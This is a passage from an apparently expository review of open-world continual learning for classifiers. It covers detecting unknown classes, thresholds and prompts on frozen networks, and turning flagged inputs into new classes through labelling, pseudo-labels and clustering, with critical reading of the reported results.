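The evidence for leaving the reserved directions out of the loss is also weak. Yang and colleagues write that including them gave the lowest open set performance in the first task, but their ablation table shows an OSCR of 68.7% with the reserved directions and 67.8% without. The version without them did much better in later tasks, but by then it also used the distillation term. Of the other additions, the correction for old classes helped most, raising average OSCR from 45.1% to 47.5%. The virtual classes and their correction added about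 1 point.

### Prompts and thresholds on a frozen network

Freezing a pretrained network prevents the drift that can still occur with fixed directions. Researchers often adapt the frozen network to new tasks by training prompts, small sets of vectors inserted into a transformer's internal sequence alongside the image. Each prompt has a key, which training pulls towards the features of its task's images. For a new image, the system compares the image's features with all the keys and favours the prompts whose keys match best.

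Pro-KT, published in 2024, added unknown detection to this design. It keeps a bank of prompts from all tasks and rejects an image if its highest raw class score falls below a threshold set for each task. ElAraby and colleagues found that images from old tasks can score lower than images from new ones even when the classifier still labels them correctly, so separate thresholds make sense.

Li, Lai and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on Pro-KT, argue in *Exploring Open-world Continual Learning with Knowns-Unknowns Knowledge Transfer* that Pro-KT separates tasks from one another but misses unknown images that fall inside a task's own region, such as a wolf among dogs. They also consider classes that return with a different appearance, as when a robot learns "dog" from golden retrievers and meets Labradors in a later task. A boundary loose enough to include the Labradors may also include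 the wolf.

HoliTrans adapts a pretrained transformer to the first task with a few added parameters and then freezes it. It multiplies the transformer's features by a fixed random matrix and applies a nonlinear function, producing up to 10,000 new features. This can make previously inseparable classes separable. Suppose a feature is 0 for dogs and either −1 or 1 for cats, so no single cut-off separates them. If one new feature keeps only the positive part and another keeps only the size of the negative part, their sum is 0 for dogs and 1 for cats.

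The classifier on top needs only two running sums over the training images:

G = Σ h hᵀ and C = Σ h yᵀ

where h is an image's vector of new features and y marks its class. A new task adds terms to both sums. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, the sums after ten tasks are the same as if all the data had been available at once. This part of the system involves no forgetting and requires no stored images.

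Setting the threshold is harder without unknown images. HoliTrans draws artificial known samples around each class mean and artificial unknowns around points between pairs of means, such as halfway between cats and dogs. It then searches for the threshold that best separates the two groups. Samples between cats and dogs may help the method reject a wolf, but they give little information about where a chair's features would lie.

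In the published algorithm, HoliTrans adds the artificial samples to the task's test set and chooses the threshold on the combined data. If the code does this, it tunes the threshold on the same labelled unknowns later used to measure its performance. A deployed system would not have these images.

On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, HoliTrans had an AUROC of 85.8%, compared with 74.5% for Pro-KT and 71.7% for MORE, the multi-head system that trains on stored images. At their own thresholds, HoliTrans accepted 19.3% of unknown images, Pro-KT 39.7% and MORE 49.2%. On CORe50, which shows the same objects in changing surroundings, HoliTrans accepted 9.7% and Pro-KT 45.1%.

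Unlike FPR95 values, these depend on how many known images each system rejects. HoliTrans's accuracy and AUROC on CORe50 are both 74.8%. This could happen if the researchers computed AUROC from the final accept-or-reject decisions, which would make it the average of the share of known images accepted and the share of unknown images rejected. In that case, HoliTrans would have rejected about 41% of the known images.

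Li and colleagues also report 20 combinations of existing continual learning methods and detectors, some with AUROCs as low as 9%. A detector with a 9% AUROC ranks unknown images above known ones 91% of the time, so reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 91%, higher than that of HoliTrans. A scoring error seems more likely than such consistent misranking, so the comparisons with Pro-KT and MORE are more informative.

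Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Open-world Continual Learning under the Constraints of Scarce Labeled Data*, address the case where only the first task has plenty of labelled images. Their system enriches each image's features with learned vectors, again chosen by matching keys, and draws a sphere around each class, centred on the mean of the class's features. Training adjusts the radius so that the class's own images fall inside and images of other classes in the same task fall outside by a margin. At test time, the system finds the class with the nearest centre and rejects the image if it lies outside that class's sphere. The spheres limit every class on all sides, but their size depends on which classes share a task. For example, the sphere for cats has to be tight if the same task includes dogs, but it might be loose enough to admit a fox if the other class is trucks.

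### A classifier that changes only locally

Even when the network is frozen, training on new classes can change the classifier on top of it. In October 2026, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* presented TA-KAN, which replaces the usual linear classifier with a task-adaptive Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN).

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a single weight per class. If training on trucks lowers the cat class's weight for one feature, the cat score changes for every image in which that feature is not zero. A KAN learns a curve for each feature instead. Here each curve is a sum of bumps, so the score for a class is

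Σ_p Σ_i w_(p,i) exp(−(z_p − c_i)² / (2σ²))

where z_p is the value of feature p, the centres c_i are evenly spaced at a distance s, σ is the width of the bumps and the weights w are learned. Suppose cats have values near −0.5 for some feature and trucks have values near 0.8. Training on trucks then changes mainly the bumps near 0.8 and leaves the cats' part of the curve almost alone.

Even so, the standard KAN classifier showed the recency bias described earlier, accepting more unknown images when the known ones came from older tasks. The paper measured this on five tasks of ImageNet-R, a dataset of cartoons, sketches, origami and other renditions of objects.

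TA-KAN tries to counter the bias by using narrower bumps for older tasks. The width for task t is α_t·s, with

α_t = α_min + ((t − 1)/(N − 1)) × (1 − α_min)

where N is the total number of tasks. With α_min at 0.5 and five tasks, the factors are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. A feature value one spacing away from a bump's centre activates the bump at 61% of its peak when the factor is 1, but only at 14% when it is 0.5. An unknown image whose features are close to those of cats therefore picks up less of the cat score. Narrow bumps also penalise unusual cats, so the paper keeps wider ones for newer tasks.

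The widths depend only on a task's place in the sequence, so the first task has the narrowest bumps from the start and nothing about it has to change later. But the schedule requires knowing N in advance. For additional tasks, the paper suggests a factor of 1, which would give them all the same width and remove the correction between them.

Training uses the true task, but at test time the system must choose a width without knowing the task. It compares the image's features from the frozen network with the prompt keys and uses the width of the best-matching task. An unknown image therefore gets the width of the task it most resembles, and a known image could get the wrong width if the match is poor.

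The same match also adjusts the detection score:

score = p_max × (1 + k)/2

where p_max is the highest softmax probability and k is the highest cosine similarity between the image and any key. Suppose the classifier gives a cat and a chair the same confidence of 0.90. If the cat's best key similarity is 0.6 and the chair's is 0.2, their scores are 0.72 and 0.54. To count as familiar, an image now has to resemble both a known class and a known task. The keys stand in for the stored examples that most distance-based detectors need.

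### How much the local classifier helps

The paper treated the next task's classes as unknowns and averaged three runs with different class orders. CUB-200 contains 200 bird species, which differ only subtly. The table shows FPR95 at the last evaluation, so lower is better.

| Classifier and score | CUB-200, 5 tasks | CUB-200, 10 tasks | CUB-200, 20 tasks | ImageNet-R, 5 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
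| Linear, softmax | 66.2% | 71.9% | 67.9% | 42.7% |
| Linear, highest raw score | 59.4% | 66.4% | 70.7% | 47.1% |
| Standard KAN, softmax | 59.7% | 71.1% | 59.7% | 42.5% |
| Standard KAN, highest raw score | 54.2% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 39.8% |
| TA-KAN, softmax | 52.1% | 70.6% | 51.4% | 40.1% |
| TA-KAN, softmax and key match | 48.7% | 68.3% | 50.5% | 39.7% |

On birds split into five tasks, the full method lowered FPR95 by more than 17 points compared with the linear classifier, and raised AUROC from 79.3% to 86.4% and accuracy from 73.9% to 80.9%. Nearly half of the unknown birds still passed as known. Switching the linear classifier from softmax to its highest raw score lowered FPR95 to 59.4%, so only part of the improvement in FPR95 required a new classifier.

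With ten tasks, the standard KAN did better than the full method, with an FPR95 of 63.2% using the key match and 57.0% using the highest raw score, compared with 68.3% for the full method. The choice of score can therefore matter more than the adaptive widths, and the best score varies between sequences.

The adaptive widths seem to help mainly late in the sequence. Averaged over the three CUB-200 splits, they lowered FPR95 at the last evaluation from 63.5% to 58.0%, but the average over all stages only from 56.0% to 55.2%. This is expected of a correction for old tasks, since there are few of them in the early stages. Making all the bumps narrow reduced FPR95 at the last evaluation to 60.1% but lowered accuracy by 2 points, while the adaptive widths barely lowered it.

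On ImageNet-R with five tasks, the full method improved on the linear classifier by only 3 points. According to the paper, this is because each class varies widely in style, so narrow bumps can exclude genuine members. With 20 tasks, the full method had an FPR95 of 42.6% and the standard KAN had 44.0%, but the standard KAN's figure had a standard deviation of 7.8 points across runs.

On ImageNet-R with five tasks, Pro-KT scored 48.6%, below the linear classifier, although the paper had given it a KAN classifier and the same pretrained transformer. MORE, with 1,000 stored images, scored 45.8%. On the five-task bird sequence, both scored within a point of the linear classifier. These reruns make Pro-KT's strong results against simple baselines in the HoliTrans experiments look even less reliable.

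TA-KAN took 0.7% longer to train than the linear classifier and 0.5% longer to classify an image. These increases are small because the frozen transformer does most of the computation in both cases.

### Unknown classes that the network has already seen

Overlap between pretraining and test classes probably helped raise TPL's accuracy, and it may also inflate these detection results. HoliTrans starts from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, whose thousands of categories include many of the everyday animals and objects in CIFAR-100. The overlap is clearer with ImageNet-R, which consists of renditions of ImageNet classes, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already trained on photographs of every class that this test treats as unknown.

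A network pretrained on foxes and dogs may already place them in separate regions, so even a rough boundary around the dogs excludes the foxes. The network has no region for a kind of object missing from pretraining and might place it anywhere. Overlap between the pretraining data and the classes learned later could also make the boundary look more durable than it is, since the network needs little change to accommodate classes whose features it already has.

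CIFAR-100 results suggest that a pretrained network could matter a lot. RARL, which trains from scratch, had an average AUROC of 66.8% over eight tasks. In the TA-KAN experiments, an ordinary linear classifier on a pretrained transformer reached 89.3% after ten tasks, and the full TA-KAN method raised this only to 90.0%. The gap between RARL and the linear classifier is far larger than the gain from either new method, though pretraining may not explain all of it because the experiments also differ in network size, image resolution and stored data.

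These tests can be defended if "unknown" means any class without a label in the current system, even one the network was pretrained on. That definition is reasonable for a shop that adds products to its catalogue, but less reassuring for a car that has to notice kinds of objects nobody has photographed before. Kim and colleagues removed overlapping ImageNet classes before pretraining MORE's network, but the papers on HoliTrans and TA-KAN report no such control. Repeating the HoliTrans and TA-KAN experiments on a network pretrained without the later classes would show how much of the detection depends on the overlap.

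### When the list of known classes grows

Vision-language models are usually trained on an even wider range of images, and their known classes can be given as a list of names. *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (Sekeh and Wisell, 2026) studies such a model across a sequence of environments, each with its own images and class names. The standard detector compares an image with the current names, converts the similarities into softmax probabilities and takes the highest probability as its score. Sekeh and Wisell ask whether names from an earlier environment could improve it.

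They propose the score

max_i (p_i + A·q_i)

where p_i is the probability of the i-th current name and q_i that of the i-th earlier name. A is positive if the two environments have similar images and texts, and negative otherwise. The score pairs names by their position in the two lists, so reordering one list could change the result.

The main theorem concerns similar environments and makes two assumptions about unknown images. The first is that the softmax denominator is at least as large for the earlier names as for the current names, which roughly means that unknown images match the earlier names at least as well overall. The second limits both how far an unknown image's best current match can exceed its average current match and how strong its best earlier match can be. Under these assumptions, the new detector's false-positive rate at a threshold λ is no higher than the standard detector's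 rate at another threshold λ′ that depends on the constants in the assumptions.

When A is positive, the extra term can only raise the score, so at the same threshold the new detector accepts at least as many unknown images as the standard one. It could still be better if it raised the scores of known images by more, but the theorem does not cover known images and so does not show this. Sekeh and Wisell state that they have not verified their assumptions, and they report no experiments.

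A second result uses the plain cosine similarity to the best-matching name. If known images score higher than unknown ones by γ on average, and ν is the sum of the two variances, then

AUROC ≥ γ² / (γ² + ν)

The bound is conservative because it holds for any distribution of scores. With a gap of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group, it guarantees an AUROC of at least 67%, whereas normally distributed scores would give 92%. Sekeh and Wisell call an environment hard if the gap is below a chosen limit. But detection can still be good with a small gap if the scores vary even less, so the label should take the spread into account.

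Sekeh and Wisell's last result concerns a detector that keeps the names from all environments in one list. It scores an image by its similarity to the best match in the list, so adding names can raise the score but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, the false-positive rate for a given set of images therefore never falls as the list grows. Sekeh and Wisell count images from past environments as unknown, whereas a class-incremental learner should keep accepting them, but the argument also applies to images from classes the system has never learned.

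Suppose a photograph of a chair has a similarity of 0.20 to "cat" and 0.18 to "dog", and the threshold is 0.25, so the detector rejects it. If the owner adds "sofa" and the chair's similarity to it is 0.27, the detector accepts the chair, although no feature has moved. Raising the threshold to 0.28 would reject the chair again. But a cat's best match is still "cat", so its score has not risen, and the higher threshold would also reject any cat that scored between 0.25 and 0.28.

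## From a flagged input to a learned class

Rejecting a truck saves the cat-and-dog classifier from a mistake, but it does not teach the classifier what a truck is. For that, someone has to collect the rejected images, find out what they show and train the classifier on them. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, defined this process formally. Written out in full, it is a loop of five steps:

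1. Reject inputs that fit no known class.
2. Collect the rejected inputs.
3. Label them.
4. Add a new class once it has enough labelled examples.
5. Refit the boundary, so that the larger classifier can still reject inputs from other unknown classes.

Bendale and Boult wanted every step to be automatic eventually, but in their own work they assumed that people provide the labels.

### A loop with people in it

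Their system, Nearest Non-Outlier (NNO), stores the mean feature vector μ_i of each class. From an initial set of classes, it learns a linear transformation W of the features and a radius τ. The score of an input x for class i is then proportional to

1 − ‖Wᵀx − Wᵀμ_i‖ / τ

A class's score is positive only within a distance τ of the class mean, and NNO rejects any input that has no positive score. To add trucks, NNO averages the features of the labelled truck images and stores the result. The means for cats and dogs stay the same, so this step causes no forgetting.

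Bendale and Boult trained NNO on 200 ImageNet classes, added 300 more in steps of 100, and tested it on all 500 plus 500 unknown classes. Its accuracy was almost 74% higher, in relative terms, than that of a nearest-mean classifier that could not reject inputs as unknown.

*A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020), co-written by Boult, later criticised this kind of test. NNO received a correct label for every training image of a new class, including images that its detector would have mistaken for a known class. In use, nobody would know to label a truck that the system had accepted as a cat. The test therefore measured rejection and learning without letting the errors of one affect the other.

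### When half the flags are false

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier receives 1,000 images, 50 of which show trucks. Its detector flags 90% of the trucks and wrongly flags 5% of the cats and dogs. The flagged images are then 45 trucks and about 48 cats and dogs, so slightly more than half belong to classes the classifier was trained on.

Because new inputs are rare, even this detector's low rate of false alarms produces as many flags as the trucks do. The table shows results for the same detector on other mixtures of 1,000 images.

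| Share of new inputs | New inputs flagged | Known inputs flagged | Flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 5% | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 33% | 300 | 33 | 90% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |

Researchers usually test on mixtures like those in the last two rows. Jafarzadeh and colleagues, for instance, used equal numbers of known and unknown images. Real detectors can be much worse than the invented one. A detector with the same rates as the best combination in *OpenCIL*'s ten-task CIFAR-100 test would catch only about 13 of the 50 trucks and still raise 48 false flags.

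If the system trains on all 93 flagged images as one new class, half of its "trucks" are cats and dogs. These are unusual cats and dogs, such as hairless cats, because the detector flags the images that fit their class least well. Training then teaches the classifier to label such cats as trucks. If the system also keeps learning from the images it accepts, it will train on the five missed trucks as cats or dogs.

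A person who checks the flagged images has to look at 93 instead of 1,000. The 48 false flags can still be useful, since correctly labelled hairless cats show where the boundary around cats is too tight. But the person will not find the five trucks that the detector missed by checking only flagged images.

The system must decide when it has collected enough flagged examples to learn a new class. A class learned from three trucks will have a poor boundary. Waiting for 300 leaves the system unable to recognize trucks for longer and lets more false flags accumulate, and a rare class may never reach the required number.

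### Which images to send for labelling

When labels are expensive, the system has to choose which images a person should label. The most unfamiliar images can be poor choices. An image can be far from every known class because it is blurred, overexposed or noisy, and labeling it does little to improve the classifier.

In their 2023 survey, Mundt and colleagues therefore set an upper limit as well as a lower one on how unfamiliar a queried image could be. Using OpenVAE's boundary, they queried images whose outlier probabilities were spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.95.

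Mundt and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, starting with 100 randomly chosen labelled images. After each round of training, the method selected another 100 images for labelling, and the network continued training from its existing weights. They ran every method five times from the same starting images, then repeated the experiment after corrupting 7.5% of the images with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion, each at five levels of severity.

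The baselines included choosing images at random, choosing those with the largest reconstruction loss, and choosing those nearest to the centres found by k-means clustering, which divides data into groups around k averages. Two other baselines chose the images with the lowest confidence or the highest entropy, estimated with Monte Carlo dropout. The table gives average accuracy.

| Selection method | 900 labels, clean | 900 labels, corrupted | 2,900 labels, clean | 2,900 labels, corrupted |
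| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 38.8% | 39.0% | 53.4% | 53.5% |
| K-means | 38.3% | 36.1% | 50.5% | 47.6% |
| Entropy | 40.1% | 38.8% | 53.7% | 50.1% |
| Lowest confidence | 40.7% | 37.9% | 54.5% | 51.9% |
| Reconstruction loss | 41.1% | 38.3% | 55.2% | 50.9% |
| Boundary, 0.5 to 0.95 | 44.7% | 43.8% | 57.4% | 56.8% |

Choosing uncertain or badly reconstructed images was slightly better than choosing at random when the images were clean, but worse when some were corrupted. These methods select images that the model handles badly, and those include corrupted ones. Random selection picks corrupted images only about as often as they occur, and the boundary method excludes the worst of them.

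The experiment has little to do with new classes, however, because the first 100 random images almost certainly covered all ten. The methods were selecting useful examples of classes that the network already knew. A truck does belong to a new class for the cat-and-dog classifier in the earlier example, but its outlier probability was about 0.998, so a limit of 0.95 would discard it along with the noise. Mundt and colleagues describe the limits as adjustable, but no limit on this score can separate trucks from noise if both lie equally far from the known classes. The system needs other evidence, such as whether several flagged images resemble one another.

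### Which examples to store, and in what order to learn

Once the trucks have labels, the system has to learn them without forgetting cats and dogs. If it replays stored images, it must choose which ones to keep, and Mundt and colleagues use the boundary for this too. They draw a random outlier probability below 0.95, convert it into a distance from the class mean, and store the image whose code lies closest to that distance. Repeating this should give a small set that reproduces the spread of the class without its most unusual members. This works only if the Weibull curve describes all the distances. In OpenVAE the curve was fitted to the largest 5% of distances, and with such a curve the method would store mostly unusual images.

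One paper compared selection methods by training a network on all of CIFAR-10, selecting a small set of images, and retraining the network on that set alone. The baselines included k-means on the images and on their latent codes. Herding adds one image at a time to keep the average of the stored codes close to the class average. Farthest-first selection always adds the image most distant from those already chosen.

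| Selection method | 300 images, clean | 300 images, corrupted | 1,500 images, clean | 1,500 images, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farthest-first | 22.8% | 22.2% | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Random | 31.2% | 30.4% | 51.4% | 51.0% |
| K-means, images | 32.9% | 30.7% | 49.6% | 48.2% |
| K-means, codes | 32.8% | 29.0% | 50.0% | 48.5% |
| Herding | 33.9% | 33.8% | 51.9% | 51.1% |
| Boundary | 34.2% | 34.2% | 53.4% | 53.3% |

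Farthest-first selection shows the problem with preferring outliers most clearly. Even from the clean images, it chose aeroplanes against strange backgrounds, half-hidden cars and barely visible birds. The boundary method did best throughout, but its lead over herding was only 0.2 points with 300 clean images and 1.5 points with 1,500. Mundt and colleagues think the gap grows because herding keeps choosing similar images near the average.

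How training uses the stored images can matter more than how the system selects them. In a separate test on sequences of two-class tasks, Mundt and colleagues compared pooling stored and new images with giving old tasks or individual classes a fixed share of each training batch. The choice of method changed accuracy by more than 5 points.

If several new classes are waiting, the system can also choose which to learn first. Mundt and colleagues computed the average outlier probability of each waiting class, then tried always adding the least familiar classes or always adding the most familiar. They compared these with random order and the usual order of the class labels, using the same first task and five runs for each. On CIFAR-100, with two classes added at a time, learning the least familiar classes first gave the best accuracy and learning the most familiar first gave the worst, with a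 difference of up to 10 points. After apples and aquarium fish, the better order continued with classes such as lawnmowers, mountains and oaks, and the worse one with pears and whales or sharks.

They suggest that varied classes give the network a broad set of features early, while similar ones confuse it. The CIFAR-100 runs kept all earlier data, so the effect there did not come from better retention of old classes whose images were no longer available. But the ranking was almost the same on spoken digits with generative replay. A system can use such an order only if it has examples of all the waiting classes before it learns them. A buffer of collected unknowns could provide those examples.

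### Refitting the boundary

An old rejection threshold may not suit a new class. NNO keeps the transformation W and the radius τ from its initial training. If trucks vary more than cats and dogs, a radius that suits the old classes will keep rejecting some trucks even after the system has learned the class.

*Online Open World Recognition* (2016) instead updates the class models and the distance measure after every labelled example. It also lets the distance measure vary across the feature space, which helped especially when the test included unknown classes. But its algorithm receives the true label of every input, which requires far more human work than labelling only the rejected inputs.

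Jafarzadeh and colleagues describe a different problem with the extreme value machine, an earlier open-world classifier that also uses Weibull curves. Each class extends half the distance to the nearest other known class. If the classifier has been trained only on cats and trucks, the cat class may cover much of the space where foxes belong. Jafarzadeh and colleagues reduced the share to 45% for the initial classes, because that best separated known from unknown images in their validation data. They gave newly discovered classes a larger share, and so looser boundaries, because these classes have perhaps 10 to 100 times fewer examples and a tight boundary would exclude too many genuine members.

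### Letting the system label most images itself

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Continual Open-World Learning*, Rios, Sydir and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce human labelling to a few per cent of the images. Their system, COUQ, keeps its own labels for images that it classifies as clearly new and sends some of the doubtful ones to a person to label.

COUQ takes its features from a frozen pretrained network. For each known class, it uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main directions in which the features vary. To compare an image with the cat class, it projects the image's features onto the cat directions and reconstructs them from the projection. The reconstruction error is small for cats and usually large for anything else. Each class has its own directions, so adding a truck class does not change the cat directions.

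When a batch of unlabelled images arrives, COUQ works as follows:

1. It scores each image by its smallest reconstruction error over the known classes. Images with high scores are probably new.
2. It sorts the probable new images into provisional classes, either with k-means or with a small network trained on a few human labels. It then fits a PCA to each provisional class.
3. It rescores each image by dividing the smallest error over the known classes by the error for the image's provisional class.
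4. It accepts its own labels, called pseudo-labels, for the top 20% of each provisional class. If human labels are available, it also queries some images. By default, half of these have ambiguous scores and half are confidently new.
5. It refits the provisional classes and returns to step 3. The new labels also train the final classifier, together with stored examples of old classes.

The division in step 3 provides the second kind of evidence that Mundt and colleagues' score lacked. Suppose a truck has an error of 8 for the nearest known class and 2 for the provisional truck class, so its score is 8/2, or 4. A cat with errors of 2 and 8 scores 0.25. An image of pure noise might have an error of 8 for both, scoring 1. The first step would rank the noise as high as the truck, but the ratio moves it into the ambiguous group. COUQ is then less likely to train on the noise as a truck, though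 a human may have to label it.

Rios and colleagues tested COUQ on five datasets, including satellite images, plants and places, with three different pretrained networks. Each task introduced several new classes, and the unlabelled data contained two images from old classes for every one from a new class. With human labels for 1.25% of the images, COUQ's AUROC for detecting new classes averaged 84.7%. With no human labels it was 79.1%, compared with 71.1% for incDFM, an earlier system designed for one new class at a time. Replay with entropy as the detection score reached 58.2% with the same number of human labels as the full COUQ system.

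They then changed one part of COUQ at a time, using a ResNet-50 as the pretrained network:

| Version | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| True labels for all confidently new images | 90.4% |
| COUQ | 88.2% |
| Random queries | 86.3% |
| Queries only for the most confidently new images | 83.3% |
| One pass instead of repeated refitting | 80.0% |
| No pseudo-labels | 77.5% |

Querying the images with the highest scores worked worse than querying at random, even without added corrupted images. In this case, that was probably because COUQ was already confident about these images, so it learned little from their human labels. Labels for images it is unsure about help it locate the boundary between the old and new classes.

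The small average gap between COUQ and the version with true labels suggests that errors did not accumulate much, as Rios and colleagues conclude. But the gap was much larger on CIFAR-100, where true labels raised AUROC from 81.6% to 90.3%, than on the other four datasets, where they changed it by at most 1.5 points.

Wrong or missing labels do more harm when the system has to name the new classes than when it only has to detect them. With human labels for 2.5% to 5% of the images, COUQ's final accuracy averaged 65.7% over all datasets and networks. The best competing method reached 54.7%, and a classifier trained with every true label reached 77.0%. On the plants, with the ResNet-50, COUQ detected new classes almost as well as the version with true labels, but its accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 87.4% for the fully labelled classifier. It was apparently much better at detecting new plants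 than at identifying them, though some of the gap also comes from having fewer labelled examples to train on.

Rios and colleagues also measured how poor pseudo-labels affect accuracy. With randomly chosen human labels and no pseudo-labels, average accuracy was 62.8%. COUQ's pseudo-labels raised it to 70.2%. Pseudo-labels chosen by softmax confidence, entropy or the margin between the top two classes lowered it to between 60% and 61%.

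These tests are easier than most real streams. A third of the images were new, so about 90% of the hypothetical detector's flags would be correct at that rate. COUQ also relies on the old classes keeping their appearance. Rios and colleagues leave changes in lighting and added noise to future work, although images from a camera in use would show both.

### Turning clusters into classes

Other systems use no human labels after the initial training and treat clusters of rejected inputs as new classes. Jafarzadeh and colleagues place a "novelty manager" between the detector and the classifier. It selects which rejected images to keep and clusters them once there are enough. It then checks how widely each cluster's features spread, and the classifier learns only the clusters that pass. The remaining images stay in memory in case later images make the pattern clearer.

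The test stream contained 2,500 images from the 1,000 ImageNet classes the system already knew and 2,500 from unknown classes. The score counted correctly classified known images and added credit for rejected unknown images according to how well the clusters matched the true classes. The version that did best with five unknown classes scored 0.59 on that test, but 0.40 when there were 50 unknown classes with only 50 images each. A system that discovered no new classes would also score 0.40 if it accepted every image and classified 80% of the known ones correctly.

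The manager usually helped. With a nearest-mean classifier and five unknown classes, the system with the manager scored 0.56, compared with 0.49 for a simple combination of softmax detection and clustering. With NNO and 50 unknown classes, however, the simple combination scored higher, 0.46 to 0.43.

In *OpenHAIV*, Xiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined existing detectors, clustering and continual learning methods in one software framework and tested it on aerial and satellite images. The system first learned 94 labelled classes, then received unlabelled images from both the known classes and 95 new ones. Accuracy was 91.3% after the first stage and 51.3% after the second with the best combination of methods. That combination used the highest raw class score for detection and iCaRL, which stores examples, for learning. With the same detector, LwF reached 44.1% and EWC 29.8%.

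Xiang and colleagues blame the decline on noise in the automatically collected classes. The best combination's detector accepted 90.6% of known images but flagged only 63.9% of unknown ones. On the invented stream of 1,000 images, those rates would produce 32 true flags and 89 false ones. But noise cannot be the only cause, since the number of classes had doubled and EWC often forgets badly even with perfect labels. Running the same two stages with true labels would separate these effects. The choice of detector also affected accuracy in ways that its detection rates don't explain. iCaRL's accuracy fell to 33.8% with ViM, a detector with similar rates.

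OpenCML (Parmar and Thakur, 2025), a system for text, also names its new classes. A banking assistant trained to recognise requests about transfers and rewards might start receiving questions about local events. OpenCML has a separate yes-or-no output for each known class and rejects a message if every output falls below its threshold. It then clusters the rejected messages and labels each cluster with a keyword extracted from it. To limit forgetting, it stores a fixed number of old messages and trains the enlarged classifier with distillation.

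When OpenCML stored 250 messages, its accuracy on a set of banking questions fell from 89.6% with 14 classes to 42.5% with 20. When it stored 1,500, accuracy fell to 54.7%. On programming questions, accuracy fell from 90.0% with three classes to 66.7% with nine when the memory was smaller, and to 71.3% when it was larger. Storing more messages helped on all four datasets, but accuracy still fell sharply on each.

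The keyword labels were 74% to 98% accurate, depending on the dataset. The figures for the clusters themselves are less trustworthy. Parmar and Thakur report homogeneity (whether a cluster contains only one class), completeness (whether a class stays in one cluster) and a V-measure, which they define as the harmonic mean of the two. In one case they report a homogeneity of 0.698, a completeness of 0.800 and a V-measure of 0.891, but a mean cannot exceed both of the numbers it averages.

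### New drones from their radio signals

*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (Liu, Meer and colleagues, 2026) applied the whole loop to identifying drones by their radio signals. New drone models and software updates keep changing the signals a monitoring station receives, so a fixed list of drones soon becomes outdated. The recordings covered 24 drone types. The system learned 18 of them and treated the other six as unknown.

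The system converts each signal into an image of its frequencies over time, and a neural network turns the image into features. The system then measures the Mahalanobis distance from these features to each known type. Each type's rejection threshold is the average distance of its own signals plus three standard deviations. If the distances followed a normal distribution, only about 0.1% of known signals would exceed this threshold. On the invented stream, that would mean about one false flag instead of 48. Such a strict threshold works well when new inputs are rare, as long as the new types lie far enough away to exceed it. Liu and colleagues report that the system rejected the unknown drones.

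Once enough rejected signals accumulate, the system tries two clustering methods with different numbers of clusters and keeps the result with the best combined quality score. It selected k-means, which placed about 92% of signals in clusters where their own drone type was the most common (a purity of 0.921). But k-means split two drone types across clusters. One of them had been recorded while hovering, filming and navigating, and each activity produced a different radio pattern.

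The classifier then trained on up to 60 signals from each new type and a limited number from each old one:

| Stored signals per old type | Accuracy on old types | Accuracy on new types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0% | 98.7% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.5% |

Without replay, the system forgot all 18 old types. Replaying five signals of each type, 90 in total, was enough to restore them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that replay is the system's main protection against forgetting.

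The perfect score is limited evidence because the experiment used one fixed division into known and unknown types. It did not test a long sequence of arrivals, so it could not show the forgetting that builds up over many rounds. The published algorithm also keeps only clusters above a minimum purity, which cannot be calculated without the true labels. A station in use would need a check based on the signals alone. If researchers measure accuracy on new types against the cluster labels, a system can score 98% while treating one drone as two.

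### Who decides what counts as a class

Kim and colleagues doubt that such a loop can run without people. The extended version of their theory assumes that correct training data are available for each new task, for two reasons. First, a system cannot generally check its own detections, so any mistake passes into the training data. Second, the right classes depend on what people want to use them for. One application may need only the label "dog", while another needs the breed.

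The novelty manager partly answers the first objection, because it keeps loose, mixed clusters out of training. But it checks whether images resemble one another, not whether they are new, so hairless cats may form a compact cluster that passes the check and becomes a separate class. COUQ also compares images with the old classes, and its results show that this can limit detection errors on favourable mixtures. It still works better with some human labels.

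Jafarzadeh and colleagues answer part of the second objection by separating recognition from naming. A robot may need to recognise an object it has met before, even if nobody has told it what the object is called. OpenCML's keywords also supply a name, but they describe whatever cluster the algorithm happened to form. Neither approach determines how fine the classes should be. Whether to split a drone into several classes by its activity cannot be determined from the radio signals alone, because it depends on what the classes are for. The split is a mistake for someone cataloguing models, but could be useful to someone who wants to know whether the drone is filming.

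A system can also get labels from its users. Kim and colleagues mention a chatbot that detects when it does not understand a message and asks the user what it means. It avoids forgetting because it stores the answer and looks it up later instead of retraining a network, but an image classifier may not be able to do the same. A person could instead look at one image from each of the classifier's clusters and decide whether the cluster should become a new class. That would settle the question of dogs and breeds with little work, but finding the 48 cats and dogs among the supposed trucks would require looking at many more images.
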